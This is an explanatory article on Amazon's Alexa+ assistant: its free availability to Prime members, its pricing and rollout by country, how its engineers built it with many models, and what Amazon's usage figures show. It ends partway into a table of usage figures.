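# Alexa+ as a free benefit of Amazon Prime

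## What became free, when and for whom

Alexa+ is Amazon's current AI assistant. People speak to it through Echo speakers and other home devices, or type to it in a phone app or on Alexa.com. Since 4 February 2026, every US member of Prime, Amazon's paid membership programme, has been able to use it at no extra charge. Several articles from autumn 2026 describe this benefit as new, and they are the source of a mistaken October start date.

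### Alexa, Alexa+ and Prime

Amazon launched the original Alexa in November 2014 with the first Echo speaker. The owner says a wake word, normally "Alexa", and then a request. Software converts the speech into text, matches the text to a command that developers have prepared, and carries out the command or reads out an answer. This works well for a fairly short list of household jobs, such as setting timers, playing music and switching lights on and off. Outside companies can add functions, which Amazon calls skills, but the user also has to find roughly the right words to use them.

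Alexa+ keeps the name, the wake word and most of the devices, but its new software runs on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Some are Amazon's own Nova models, and others come from the AI company Anthropic. In its original announcement, which it has since revised several times, Amazon (2025) describes an assistant that can follow half-formed requests and carry a conversation over from a speaker to a phone. A parent can forward a school's emails to it and ask it to put every early dismissal in the family calendar. Amazon also describes Alexa+ as "agentic", meaning that it can carry out a task in several steps. In Amazon's example, the assistant finds a repair service on the web for a broken oven, arranges the visit and reports back. These are Amazon's descriptions of its own product, and they don't show how reliably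 the features work.

Prime is an older and much broader product than Alexa+. Its members pay a regular fee for a bundle of benefits. In the US, according to Amazon (2026), these include free shipping on more than 300 million items, films and live sport on Prime Video, music, and discounts on fuel, healthcare and restaurant delivery. The bundle now also includes Alexa+. "Free" means that members pay nothing beyond the membership fee, and Amazon describes the offer as both "free" and "at no additional cost".

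### The date of the US release

Amazon unveiled Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, after a series of delays and more than a year after its first public preview. Fortune (2025) reported from the event that Amazon planned to charge $20 a month for the assistant but give it free to Prime members, and that a limited number of customers would get access in March.

Early Access, Amazon's name for the free trial period before it formally releases Alexa+ in a country, then lasted a little under a year. Amazon let people in gradually, and says tens of millions had joined by the end.

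Alexa+ became generally available in the US on 4 February 2026. Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, posted that day that it was "now available to everyone in the U.S. and free for all Prime members". The Tech Outlook's *Alexa+ now available for everyone in the US* (2026) reproduces the dated post. GeekWire, a technology news site, also reported at the time that the benefit started "today" for all US Prime members. Its article draws on an interview with Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, so it does not depend on Panay's post.

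The release meant Prime members no longer had to wait for an invitation. Alexa+ was already free for them during Early Access, and Amazon had promised it would stay free for them afterwards. The change was arguably larger for people outside Prime, who would from then on have to pay $19.99 a month for the full assistant.

Later dates seem to come from two sources, the first of which is Amazon's own website. On 1 September 2026, Amazon amended the page on which it had announced the US release. A note at the top says that the company wanted to describe the tiers better, and confirms that Alexa+ became free for Prime members in February 2026. The text below the note still reads like a new announcement, with "now available" in its opening line. Customer Experience Dive (2026), a trade publication, then reported that Amazon had "announced Tuesday" that the assistant was free for all Prime members.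 The report dates from September, since it places an August earnings call "last month", and 1 September was a Tuesday. The publication most likely mistook the amended page for a new announcement. The same report also places the first launch of Alexa+ "earlier this year", although it took place in 2025.

The second route is through explainers, short articles in which consumer technology sites remind readers of something they may already own. In *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, published on the technology site Engadget on 20 October, Hively (2026) wrote that Alexa+ "is now free for all Amazon Prime members". This had been true for eight months, but a reader could easily take "now" to mean "as of this week". In the page's metadata, Engadget's editors gave the article's purpose as "Evergreen", a newsroom term for material that does not depend on a recent event.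 Roepel (2026) had published a similar reminder, *Your Amazon Prime Subscription Comes With An Alexa Upgrade You Should Use More*, on the technology site BGR three weeks earlier, in September, so the offer could hardly have begun in October.

Engadget's own earlier coverage also rules out an October start. On 19 August, Moon (2026) reported there, in *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free*, that Alexa+ had always been free for Prime subscribers. The "now free" in the headline referred to a separate, new offer for owners of Amazon's Fire TV devices. Moon's article wrongly dates the unveiling of Alexa+ to 2026.

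### The terms in the United States

Amazon offers Alexa+ to US customers in three main forms: a Prime benefit, a standalone subscription, and a free chat tier. The first two provide the same assistant and differ only in how customers pay for it, while the free chat tier offers much less.

| | With Prime | Free chat tier | Standalone subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing beyond the Prime fee | Nothing | $19.99 a month |
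| Who can use it | The member's whole household | Anyone | The subscriber's whole household |
| Where it works | Echo and other Alexa devices, the Alexa app, Alexa.com | The Alexa app and Alexa.com | Echo and other Alexa devices, the Alexa app, Alexa.com |
| Form | Voice and text | Text | Voice and text |
| Amount of use | Unlimited | Limited | Unlimited |

The word "unlimited" contrasts Alexa+ with other AI assistants, whose free versions typically stop or switch to a weaker model after a certain amount of use. Rausch told GeekWire that Amazon had in mind people who use AI tools but cannot or do not want to pay for a subscription, including students who move from one chatbot to the next as they reach each limit. Under the small print of Amazon's announcement, use must comply with the company's policies, and features that involve Ring, Amazon's brand of home cameras and doorbells, require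 additional subscriptions. Amazon states only that access to the free chat tier depends on how much a person uses it, and does not specify a number of messages.

One Prime membership covers everyone in the household who uses a shared speaker. During set-up, Alexa+ creates a profile for the member, helps invite other people in the home to create their own, and offers to learn each person's voice so that it can tell them apart.

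Some Prime members have to activate Alexa+ before they can use it. According to Amazon's help page *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, activation is automatic for people who join Prime through Alexa or buy the standalone subscription, Alexa+ Standard. Anyone who joined Prime through another Amazon service must activate Alexa+ separately. That presumably includes most members, who signed up for delivery or video. They can activate it on Amazon's website, by logging in at Alexa.com, or by telling an Echo device to upgrade. GeekWire cites an estimate from the research firm Consumer Intelligence Research Partners of more than 200 million individual Prime members in the US. All of them are entitled to Alexa+, but the estimate does not show how many have ever turned it on.

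Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* explains that members who cancel Prime keep Alexa+ until their paid period ends, while those who deactivate only the assistant lose it immediately. Standalone subscribers who cancel keep it until the end of the billing cycle. Amazon does not let customers deactivate the free chat tier in the app or on the web.

### Free use without Prime: Fire TV and shopping

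From the general release in February 2026 until mid-August, Americans without Prime had to pay for the subscription to use the full Alexa+ on a home device. On 19 August Amazon made an exception for Fire TV, its software for smart televisions and for the sticks and boxes that plug into them. The offer covers all current Fire TV Sticks, the Fire TV Cube, Amazon's Ember televisions and sets from other makers, including Hisense and Panasonic, that come with Alexa+. Amazon upgrades these devices automatically, with nothing to download or activate, whether or not the owner has Prime. The offer is limited to the US, though Amazon has left open the possibility of adding other regions and devices.

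With free Alexa+ on a television, viewers can search for a film by describing it, narrow the results with follow-up requests, and ask general questions. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV*, they can also adjust lights, lock a paired smart lock and see the live picture from a compatible Ring camera. Mehta (2026), in *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free*, lists three omissions: Routines, which are stored sequences of actions that run together; searches for particular moments in Ring recordings, such as yesterday's delivery; and other home automation modes.

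The free upgrade on Fire TV does not extend to a household's other devices. Mehta points out that Echo devices still require Prime or the standalone subscription. A household with neither that owns a compatible Fire TV and an Echo will therefore have Alexa+ on the TV and the original Alexa on the Echo. Amazon's help page on activation still has a line ruling out free use on Echo, Fire TV and Fire tablets, but that line predates the August offer and no longer holds for compatible Fire TVs in the US.

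Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced to US customers in May 2026, is another, narrower exception. Customers can use it in the search bar of Amazon's shopping app and website without Prime or an Echo. It compares products, shows up to a year of price history and can automate routine purchases. It carries the Alexa brand and uses some of its AI, but it is not the general-purpose assistant that Prime includes.

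### Other countries

Canada is the only country besides the US where Amazon has fully released Alexa+. Amazon opened Early Access there on 20 November 2025 (Amazon, 2025) and made Alexa+ available to everyone, in English and French, on 11 June 2026. As in the US, there are three tiers: unlimited use for Prime members, a free text chat with limits, and a subscription, which costs C$27.99 a month plus tax. *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here's What's Changed* (Quintet, 2026) reported the same tiers on the day of the release.

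Elsewhere, Amazon promises Prime members the free benefit in the future. Amazon (2026) last revised its list of start dates and prices on 28 October 2026, just before the Japanese launch. At that point Alexa+ was available or about to launch in 13 countries, 11 of which were in Early Access.

| Country | Early Access began | Status at the end of October 2026 | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
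| United States | March 2025 | Full release on 4 February 2026 | $19.99 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 | Full release on 11 June 2026 | C$27.99 plus tax |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | Early Access | 399 pesos, later |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 | Early Access | £19.99, later |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
| Germany | 7 May 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
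| Austria | 7 May 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
| France | 26 May 2026 | Early Access | €22.99, later |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | Early Access | R$99.90, later |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 | Early Access | A$29.99, later |
| India | 16 September 2026 | Early Access | 2,000 rupees, later |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | Early Access | 3,000 yen, later |

"Later" in the table means after Early Access ends in that country. Until then, Alexa+ is free to anyone with access, whether or not they have Prime. Customers can get access by buying a new eligible Echo device, or they can register a compatible device they already own and wait for an invitation. A British household without Prime may therefore be using Alexa+ while a Prime member next door is still waiting. Amazon's British launch statement did not make this especially clear, because it invited customers to join Early Access but also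 had a section headed "Alexa+ is free for Prime members in the UK".

Amazon has been reluctant to commit to an end date for Early Access. When the British programme opened, MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* (2026) noted that the company had not said how long it would last. In Germany, Alexa+ was at first due to be free until 15 September, according to ifun.de's *Alexa+ jetzt auch in Deutschland* (2026). That day passed without a full release, and Hüber's *Alexa+ im Browser* still described the German service as Early Access on 10 November. The two completed trials offer little basis for a forecast, since the US trial lasted nearly a year and Canada's less than seven months, while Mexico's had already run for nine months by late October.

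The claim that Alexa+ is free for "all Prime members" is therefore accurate in the US and Canada but premature in the other 11 countries. In India it will remain untrue even after Early Access, because only members on the full Prime plan will keep Alexa+ at no extra cost. Those on the cheaper Prime Lite and Prime Shopping Edition plans will have to pay 2,000 rupees a month for it, the same as people with no membership. Amazon also plans to bring Alexa+ to more than 10 further countries in 2027, but Prime members there cannot get it yet.

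The product also varies by country. In the UK, Alexa+ launched on most Echo devices, compatible Fire TVs and the Alexa app, but without a browser version. Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK*, reported that the website arrived on 20 July, four months after the launch. German users waited six months for theirs. The assistant's usefulness for errands also depends on which local companies Amazon has signed up. For example, it works with the booking service OpenTable in the UK and with TheFork in Spain, but Amazon said several of its German partners would not be added until later in the year.

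### What was new in October 2026

Amazon announced a line of Alexa tablets on 8 October, which may have made the mistaken date easier to believe. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) describes three models with screens of roughly 8, 11 and 12 inches, priced from $229. They run Android, with access to Google's app store. Alexa+ is built into the system, personalises the home screen and can hold hands-free live sessions.

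Five Echo and Alexa devices followed on 28 October. Amazon (2026) introduced a new Echo Dot, its small speaker, at $99.99, and a version of the larger Echo Studio with a camera, at $249.99. The camera lets the assistant respond to things a person holds up, for example by explaining the rules of a board game from its box. The other three were the Echo Show 16, a 16-inch smart display with Fire TV built in; the Echo Time, a bedside clock without a camera; and the Alexa Photo Frame. American buyers of a new Echo speaker still need Prime or the subscription to use the full assistant on it. But in countries still in Early Access, buying an eligible Echo is one of the two ways to get Alexa+.

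Japan joined those countries on 29 October. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026), from a Japanese mobile technology site, confirms that the service is free during Early Access and will then cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra with Prime. Japanese customers can also get access by buying a new Fire TV device. Some errands that Amazon advertises elsewhere were not available at launch. Amazon still planned to add restaurant bookings through Tabelog, food orders through Uber Eats and Demae-can, and tickets through Ticket Pia.

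## How Alexa+ works, according to its engineers

Alexa+ uses more than 70 AI models, along with software that connects them to calendars, lights, booking services and news. Most of what the public knows about its design comes from Amazon, mainly from interviews with Rausch and a talk that three Amazon employees gave in December 2025 at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains an automatically generated transcript of the talk, which is garbled in places. The speakers knew the system firsthand and were fairly candid about what went wrong, but they were also promoting a product and gave very few measurements.

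### From fixed rules to more than 70 models

The original Alexa's fixed rules took a lot of human work. In Automated's podcast interview *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), Rausch recalled that comedy writers had helped build a database of jokes and replies. Customers often asked Alexa to marry them, for example, so somebody had to write an answer. When no rule fitted a request, the assistant could only say that it couldn't help. This frustrated users, but the fixed rules also meant that Amazon knew in advance nearly everything Alexa could say.

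A system built on language models is more flexible and harder to predict. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, gave the re:Invent audience the example of someone remarking that the room looks dark. A language model can usually tell, as most people would, that the speaker wants light, but it may then try to switch on a lamp that the household does not own. Amazon therefore had to connect the models to accurate information about each home. It also had to keep older features working, such as customers' stored routines. Rausch said that the rebuild took 18 months. According to TechRadar's *Enough chit-chat*, the new system remains compatible with 97% of the devices that run Alexa.

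Rausch told Automated that Amazon trains and fine-tunes its 70-odd models for different tasks. Amazon's own models handle most of the traffic. The others come through Bedrock, an AWS service that gives developers access to models from many companies, including Anthropic. Bedrock offered over a hundred models by October 2026, according to an AWS executive cited in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026).

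The figure of 70 probably includes conventional machine learning models as well as general-purpose chatbots. Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, said at re:Invent that the system has many of these conventional models, each built for a narrow job. Amazon has not published a list of the models.

### A lunch booking, step by step

In its technical account of the launch, Amazon gave the example of a customer who asks Alexa+ to reserve lunch at a favourite restaurant and share the plan with a friend. The assistant books the table and then texts the friend. The account does not describe the internal steps, but Tran described the main stages of handling a reminder request, and a lunch booking would presumably go through similar stages.

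As soon as the device detects the wake word, and before the customer says anything else, Alexa+ looks up the account, the device and its time zone. The latest Echo devices do some of the speech and audio processing themselves, on Amazon's AZ3 chips, according to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*. Speech recognition software then identifies the words. Rausch says the system also considers intonation and cadence, which can show whether a speaker is anxious or pleased.

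A routing system chooses a model for the request, balancing speed against accuracy. A language model then selects the right "expert", Amazon's term for a bundle of APIs, instructions and tools for one domain, such as music or smart home control. An API is a defined interface through which one program requests an action from another. The lunch request needs one expert for restaurant bookings and another for messages.

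Once the restaurant expert is loaded, the model selects the right API and supplies the values it requires, such as the restaurant, date, time and number of people. Some of these are in the request, while others, such as the name of the favourite restaurant, have to come from what Alexa+ has stored about the customer. If a detail is missing, the assistant needs to ask for it. The model can call the messaging API only after the booking service returns a confirmed time, because the text to the friend has to include it. The system then composes a reply and converts it into speech. Rausch explained in TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered* that Amazon keeps replies shorter on speakers than on screens, since few people want to stand and listen to a long answer.

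It is less clear how many such combinations Alexa+ can handle. In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal planning documents for Moonraker, an unreleased extension of the assistant. Bonggolto (2026) summarised the report in *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* and wrote that Moonraker, unlike Alexa+, could complete several connected tasks from a single request. This seems to conflict with the lunch example, which Amazon had been using since February 2025. Both could be true if Alexa+ can handle some common pairs of tasks and Moonraker is meant for longer or less familiar combinations. Moonraker could need more than $100 million of graphics processors in 2026, and Amazon staff were debating whether to delay it or scale it back.

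### Why Amazon divides the work among experts

Tran thought choosing the expert was probably the hardest and most important step, because the system can rarely recover from a wrong choice. His main example was a request from Rupanagudi, who wanted to know whenever Daisy, his golden retriever, had not been fed by noon. An expert for notifications, reminders or calendars could plausibly handle it. Alexa+ also has to identify which dog is Daisy, find a camera that covers the feeding spot, and repeat the check every day.

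Small error rates add up over a sequence like this. If the model makes four choices in a row (the expert, the API, the parameters and their values), gets each one right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole request succeeds about 81% of the time. At 99% per choice, the figure rises to 96%. These percentages are illustrative, as Tran did not give Amazon's own.

The argument for experts is based on how language models use their instructions. A model receives a prompt containing the customer's words and any instructions, tool descriptions and background information the engineers have included. Tran's team first added examples of requests and the matching API calls, which helped. They added more as they found bugs, and accuracy began to fall. Some examples contradicted each other, and others made the model respond too narrowly. The team eventually removed many of them.

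Information that helps the model with one request can interfere with another. The model needs a list of the lights in the house to turn on the right one, but the same list makes mistakes more likely when the customer asks for music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because a fix for the smart home could cause a new problem in music.

Dividing functions into experts keeps much of this material out of the prompt. If an assistant had 50 experts with 20 APIs each, the model would pick one of 50 experts and then one of 20 APIs, instead of choosing among 1,000 APIs at once. The prompt for a song request need not include any information about lamps. This adds a decision, and if the model picks the wrong expert, the correct API may not be among its options.

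Better models may need less of this help. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, said in VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa* that models from the Claude 3.0 generation would have struggled to use so many tools at once. Tran said worked examples had been more useful when models were weaker. But a shorter prompt is faster to process, so Amazon would have some reason to keep the experts even if they were no longer needed for accuracy.

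The engineers also rewrote the APIs to make their purpose obvious. An API named "create reminder" needs no instruction saying that it creates reminders, and Tran found that including one reduced accuracy. He recalled the team's excitement when the rebuilt system first worked more than half the time, although most of the work still lay ahead. He did not say what success rate Amazon eventually accepted.

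### Reducing the delay

Once the system was accurate enough, it was too slow. People who type to a chatbot can watch the answer appear, but someone who asks Alexa to turn on a light expects it to come on almost at once. Rupanagudi put the limit at a second or two for the original Alexa. Alexa+ has to respond about as quickly, even when a task will run in the background for days, because the customer still expects a prompt acknowledgement.

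*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes another voice system, puts the time needed to detect the end of speech and recognise the words at 150 to 300 milliseconds, and the time to produce the first spoken sound at another 100 to 200. To keep the total below about one second, the paper sets a target of roughly 500 milliseconds for the language model to begin its answer. If Alexa+ had to make four such model calls one after another, they alone would take at least two seconds.

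Amazon's engineers began with conventional methods:

- They ran independent API calls at the same time.
- They let later stages begin before the customer had finished speaking, so that a phrase like "let me know when" could already point to the reminder expert.
- They fetched likely information in advance, starting at the wake word.

All of this helped, but not enough, and they turned to methods specific to language models.

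#### Shorter output and shorter prompts

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model can process many tokens of a prompt together but normally generates its output one token at a time. In Kazuya's transcript, Tran gives a rough estimate that each output token takes several orders of magnitude more time than each input token.

The team therefore cut the model's output wherever it could. Developers often ask a model to write out its reasoning before it acts, a technique called chain of thought, which can improve accuracy and makes errors easier to find. But it generates a lot of text that the customer never hears. Amazon used it in development and turned it off in the live system to make responses faster, even though this might reduce accuracy.

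The engineers also shortened prompts, partly through what Tran called minification. A lamp or speaker may have a long identifier that the language model does not need in full, so the software substitutes a short label in the prompt and restores the original in the output. They also used language models to suggest clearer instructions with fewer words and examples. Models divide text into tokens differently, sometimes even between versions from the same company, so an abbreviation that saves time with one model may save little with the next. This is a drawback because Amazon designed the system to change models easily.

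#### Prompt caching

Much of the prompt is the same for every request, including the description of the assistant's role and the list of available experts. With prompt caching, the system stores the results of processing this shared text and reuses them, so the model processes only what is new. This works only if the shared text is identical each time and comes before the customer's words and other changing details. Minification also helps, because an identifier unique to one household would otherwise prevent a match.

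Prompt caching is now standard in commercial models, but Tran said that it did not exist when his team needed it, and that they developed their own version with AWS and the model providers. The team also found that models tend to give more weight to instructions near the end of a prompt. Caching requires the permanent instructions to be at the beginning, so the engineers had to find an order that suited both the models and caching.

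#### Speculative execution

In speculative execution, the system starts a likely action before confirming that it is right. Amazon sends the same request to a small, fast model and a larger, more accurate one. The small model responds first, and Alexa+ begins calling the APIs that model selected. If the larger model selects the same ones, the customer gets a faster response. If not, the system discards the early work and uses the larger model's selection. Tran said the small model was right in a lot of cases but gave no percentage.

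Tran's rule was that an early call must either have no unintended side effects or be reversible. Alexa+ could look for available tables while the larger model is still working, but it should not book one, since a mistaken booking affects the restaurant and may cost the customer money.

*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) tests a similar idea on a voice assistant that runs on the user's device. In an offline experiment, a neural model predicted the right tool substantially more often than simple rules did. The researchers still chose the rules, because on that hardware a language model would probably not finish its prediction before the user stopped speaking. The main model then checks the result, much as Amazon's larger model does. The study supports the general method, although Alexa+ runs its models in data centres with far more computing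 power.

#### Fewer calls to the model

According to Tran, using the language model fewer times per request helped more than any of these techniques. Amazon combined groups of small APIs into larger ones. A booking that once needed separate calls to find a restaurant, check for a free table and reserve it might then need only one call, and so only one decision by the model. Amazon also fine-tuned models on the kinds of requests Alexa customers make, which made the models faster.

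Outside research makes this ranking plausible. *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026) estimates that an extra 500 milliseconds for a language model to select tools would lengthen a response by between 25% and 250%, depending on how long the main model takes. It proposes a much simpler selection method that takes only a few milliseconds. Amazon has not published comparable before-and-after times for Alexa+, so readers cannot tell how much each of its methods contributed.

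### Predictable actions and free conversation

Language models can give different answers to the same question. This is often welcome in conversation, but a request to turn on the kitchen light should have the same result every time. Tran said it was not acceptable to play the right music on the right speaker only most of the time.

As the engineers made Alexa+ faster and more consistent, it also became more robotic, so they reintroduced some variation. A customer who says "I'm bored" may get an offer of music one day and a return to an earlier conversation about holidays another day. The engineers wanted the assistant's replies to vary while its actions stayed consistent, but the two are not always easy to separate, since a suggestion can easily lead to a purchase or a booking.

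Much of this depends on choosing what information to give the model, which Tran called context engineering. He described a model that invents 67 speakers in a home that has five, then fails to play music because it chose one that does not exist. An accurate list of speakers makes that mistake less likely. Past conversations help the assistant follow a topic from one day to the next, but they lengthen the prompt, so Amazon summarises them and leaves some out.

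Amazon added safety checks before and after the models, and safety instructions in the prompts. Rausch similarly told Automated that Alexa+ resists attempts to make it repeat false news because it is more than a single model. He was referring to an outside test, and added that he did not think Alexa was perfect.

### News and current information

A language model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data, so Alexa+ has to look up recent information to answer a question about last night's match or this morning's news. Basing the answer on the information it finds is called grounding. In the usual form, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer.

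At the launch, Amazon named the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post, TIME, Forbes, Business Insider, Politico and USA Today among its news partners, along with publications from Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox. It said more than 200 other outlets were taking part. These agreements give Alexa+ a large supply of professionally edited reporting, so it doesn't have to rely on general web search results.

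Alexa+ can give a wrong answer even when its sources are good. The search can return an old article, the model can misread a correct one, and an answer may combine a retrieved fact with something from the model's training. Tran described a related difficulty in deciding how far the assistant should embellish a plain answer, for example by teasing the Yankees when it talks to a Red Sox fan. The number of partners shows the breadth of material available to Alexa+, but measuring its accuracy requires tests such as the audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *From demo to production* (Sivashunmugam, 2026), a paper by Amazon's engineers, describes the lessons of generative search in Alexa+ for a technical audience.

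### Services without an API

Many businesses have a website but no API that Alexa+ could use, or have an API that covers only some of what customers want. For these cases, Amazon made Alexa+ able to navigate websites as a person would. This is how it could arrange the oven repair in Amazon's launch example. Rausch compared the approach to Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude operate a computer through its screen.

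Web navigation lets Alexa+ reach companies that have never built anything for it, but it is probably less dependable than an API. A website can change its layout, ask for a login or show an unexpected pop-up, and the model has to interpret each page before it acts. Web navigation is also slower, though this matters less if the customer does not have to wait. In its account, Amazon does not say how often web navigation succeeds or how many tasks depend on it.

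Alexa+ can also work with another company's AI agent, even one that runs on a different model. Rausch told VentureBeat that language models coordinate Alexa+'s use of APIs, websites and outside agents. For instance, Alexa+ could pass a customer's wishes to a restaurant chain's own booking agent, which would handle the details.

Some jobs continue after the conversation ends. Rausch has pointed to growing interest in a feature that monitors Ticketmaster for high-demand tickets, and the check on Daisy's meals works in a similar way. Delay is less of a problem for these tasks, but errors are harder to notice than a light that fails to come on, because a customer who never receives a ticket alert may assume there were no tickets.

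### Which model does the work

Amazon decided early on to use more than one model, partly because no single model then available was good enough at everything. The engineers kept this arrangement in the live system, where it let them match models to tasks and account for cost and computing capacity. A command as simple as "Alexa, stop" does not need a language model. Tran also mentioned questions about a school timetable that a parent has emailed to Alexa+. A language model could answer them, but only if the system put the whole document into the prompt. The transcript is unclear here, but he seems to have meant that a smaller, purpose-built model does the job just as well.

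Choosing among so many models is difficult. Sending every request to several of them and keeping the best answer would waste most of the computing Amazon paid for. Tran said the company uses a combination of techniques but gave no details.

Since before the launch, news reports and Amazon have given conflicting accounts of how much Alexa+ relies on Anthropic's models. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Claude would primarily power the new Alexa, according to an excerpt in MacDailyNews' *After in-house AI effort fails, Amazon to turn to Anthropic's Claude* (2024). CNBC's sources said in February 2025 that Claude was handling most customer questions. Amazon called that report false. PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities* quotes a company statement that Amazon's own Nova models had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including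 complex ones. Early Access had not yet opened to the public, so those conversations presumably came from a fairly small group of testers.

Rausch's statement that Amazon's models handle most of the traffic is more recent. The podcast came out on 3 June 2026, but he seems to have recorded it around the end of March, because he describes the British launch of 19 March as about a week and a half old. Later in June, The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) listed Alexa among the Amazon products that rely heavily on Claude. The article drew on a report by The Information that Amazon was considering OpenAI and other suppliers because a new contract would tie its payments to Anthropic more closely to use from 2027.

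These accounts can be reconciled. In a share of traffic, a request for the weather counts as much as a complicated travel plan, so Nova could handle most conversations while Claude handled many of the difficult ones and accounted for a large part of the cost. Amazon said its 70% included complex requests, but it gave no separate figure for them, so this split remains possible.

Amazon also appears to be moving requests from Claude to its own models to reduce costs, according to internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026. The documents are described in TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of another Business Insider report. They also show Amazon making more use of caching and predictable responses to avoid unnecessary computation. At re:Invent, the engineers had presented caching mainly as a way to save time, but it evidently saves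 money as well.

Amazon's own models also changed during 2026. In July the company began to wind down most of the Nova family, including Premier and Omni, and to concentrate on one new frontier model (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). On 1 December it introduced Ergo, a model for businesses whose weights anyone can download. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes Ergo as part of a push for much cheaper AI. Descriptions of Alexa+ as a mixture of Nova and Claude, which were accurate at the launch, may therefore soon be out of date.

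Customers cannot follow these changes because Alexa+ has no menu of models. Rausch argues that people do not care which model they are using as long as it gets the job done, and he told VentureBeat that he could not say which one had produced a given response. Amazon's engineers can presumably find out from their records, but outside testers see only the finished answer and cannot tell whether a mistake came from the model, the choice of expert or the information in the prompt. Bedrock also lets Amazon replace a model while the service is running, so the same question may go to a different model a month later with no visible sign of the change.

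## What Amazon's usage figures show

Since February 2026, Amazon has repeatedly reported that people with Alexa+ use it much more than they used the original Alexa. It has been far less clear about how many people have Alexa+. Heavier use is also only indirect evidence that the assistant does its jobs well, and Amazon collected nearly all of these figures itself and chose which ones to publish.

### How many people have used Alexa+

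Amazon's main figure is that "tens of millions" of customers had joined Early Access by the US release. According to Customer Experience Dive, the programme had reached just over 100,000 people in the weeks after launch. Growth was very fast, but Amazon controlled the pace, at first through invitations and later partly through automatic upgrades. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* describes Prime members who noticed the change only when Alexa began to sound or behave differently. Some of them complained about requests for Christmas songs, so Early Access was probably still running at the time. If Amazon counts these people as having joined, its total includes some who never asked for Alexa+.

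Taken literally, "tens of millions" could mean from 20 million to more than 90 million, or between a tenth and nearly half of the 200 million or more US Prime members estimated by Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, the research firm GeekWire cited. This fraction would not be a take-up rate, because Early Access also admitted people without Prime and had opened in Canada and Mexico by the end of the US trial. Amazon also counts customers, which may mean accounts, while the research firm estimates individuals.

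Some of Amazon's larger figures cover much more than Alexa+. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, which Amazon (2026) published in part, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Alexa had 600 million "active endpoints" across home devices, cars, offices, Fire TV and Prime Video. One household can have several endpoints, and the total combines those that run Alexa+ with those that still run the original Alexa.

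With its second-quarter results on 30 July, Amazon (2026) reported that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "new Alexa experiences". It did not define the phrase, which presumably includes its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Jassy said on that day's earnings call that more than 350 million customers had used the assistant in the previous 12 months (StatementDog, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). The shopping assistant alone could therefore account for the "hundreds of millions", regardless of how many people use Alexa+.

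Even the 350 million figure mostly reflects use of an older product. Alexa for Shopping replaced an assistant called Rufus on 13 May, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), so Amazon was offering Rufus for more than nine of those 12 months. Jassy also said that active users had nearly doubled and interactions had grown more than fivefold in a year. Those comparisons are with Rufus in 2025 and don't directly measure how much people use Alexa+ at home.

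Outside research gives a rough sense of scale. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* between 17 and 23 February, about two weeks after the general release of Alexa+. They found that 44% used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini. They also asked about Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude and Character.ai, but their results include no figure for Alexa+.

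The survey is more useful on hardware. About a third of respondents said they had a smart speaker, such as an Echo or an Apple HomePod. That would be about 90 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the US, fewer than half the estimated number of Prime members. If both estimates are about right, more than 100 million members have no smart speaker, although they can still use Alexa+ on a phone, a computer or a compatible television.

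The research firm EMARKETER forecast that 22.7% of the US population would use some version of Alexa in 2026, and that the upgrade would reach most of them. With a population of about 340 million, that is roughly 77 million Alexa users, at least 39 million of them with access to Alexa+, which is consistent with Amazon's "tens of millions". But EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* points out that a product switched on by default reaches many people instantly, so the forecast is a better guide to how many people will have Alexa+ than to how many will want it.

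### How much more people use it

Amazon has been more specific about the increase in use. Most of its figures come from the February announcement, Jassy's letter and Rausch's interview with Automated.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Amazon, in its announcement | Interaction "more than twice as much overall" | The original Alexa, by implication |
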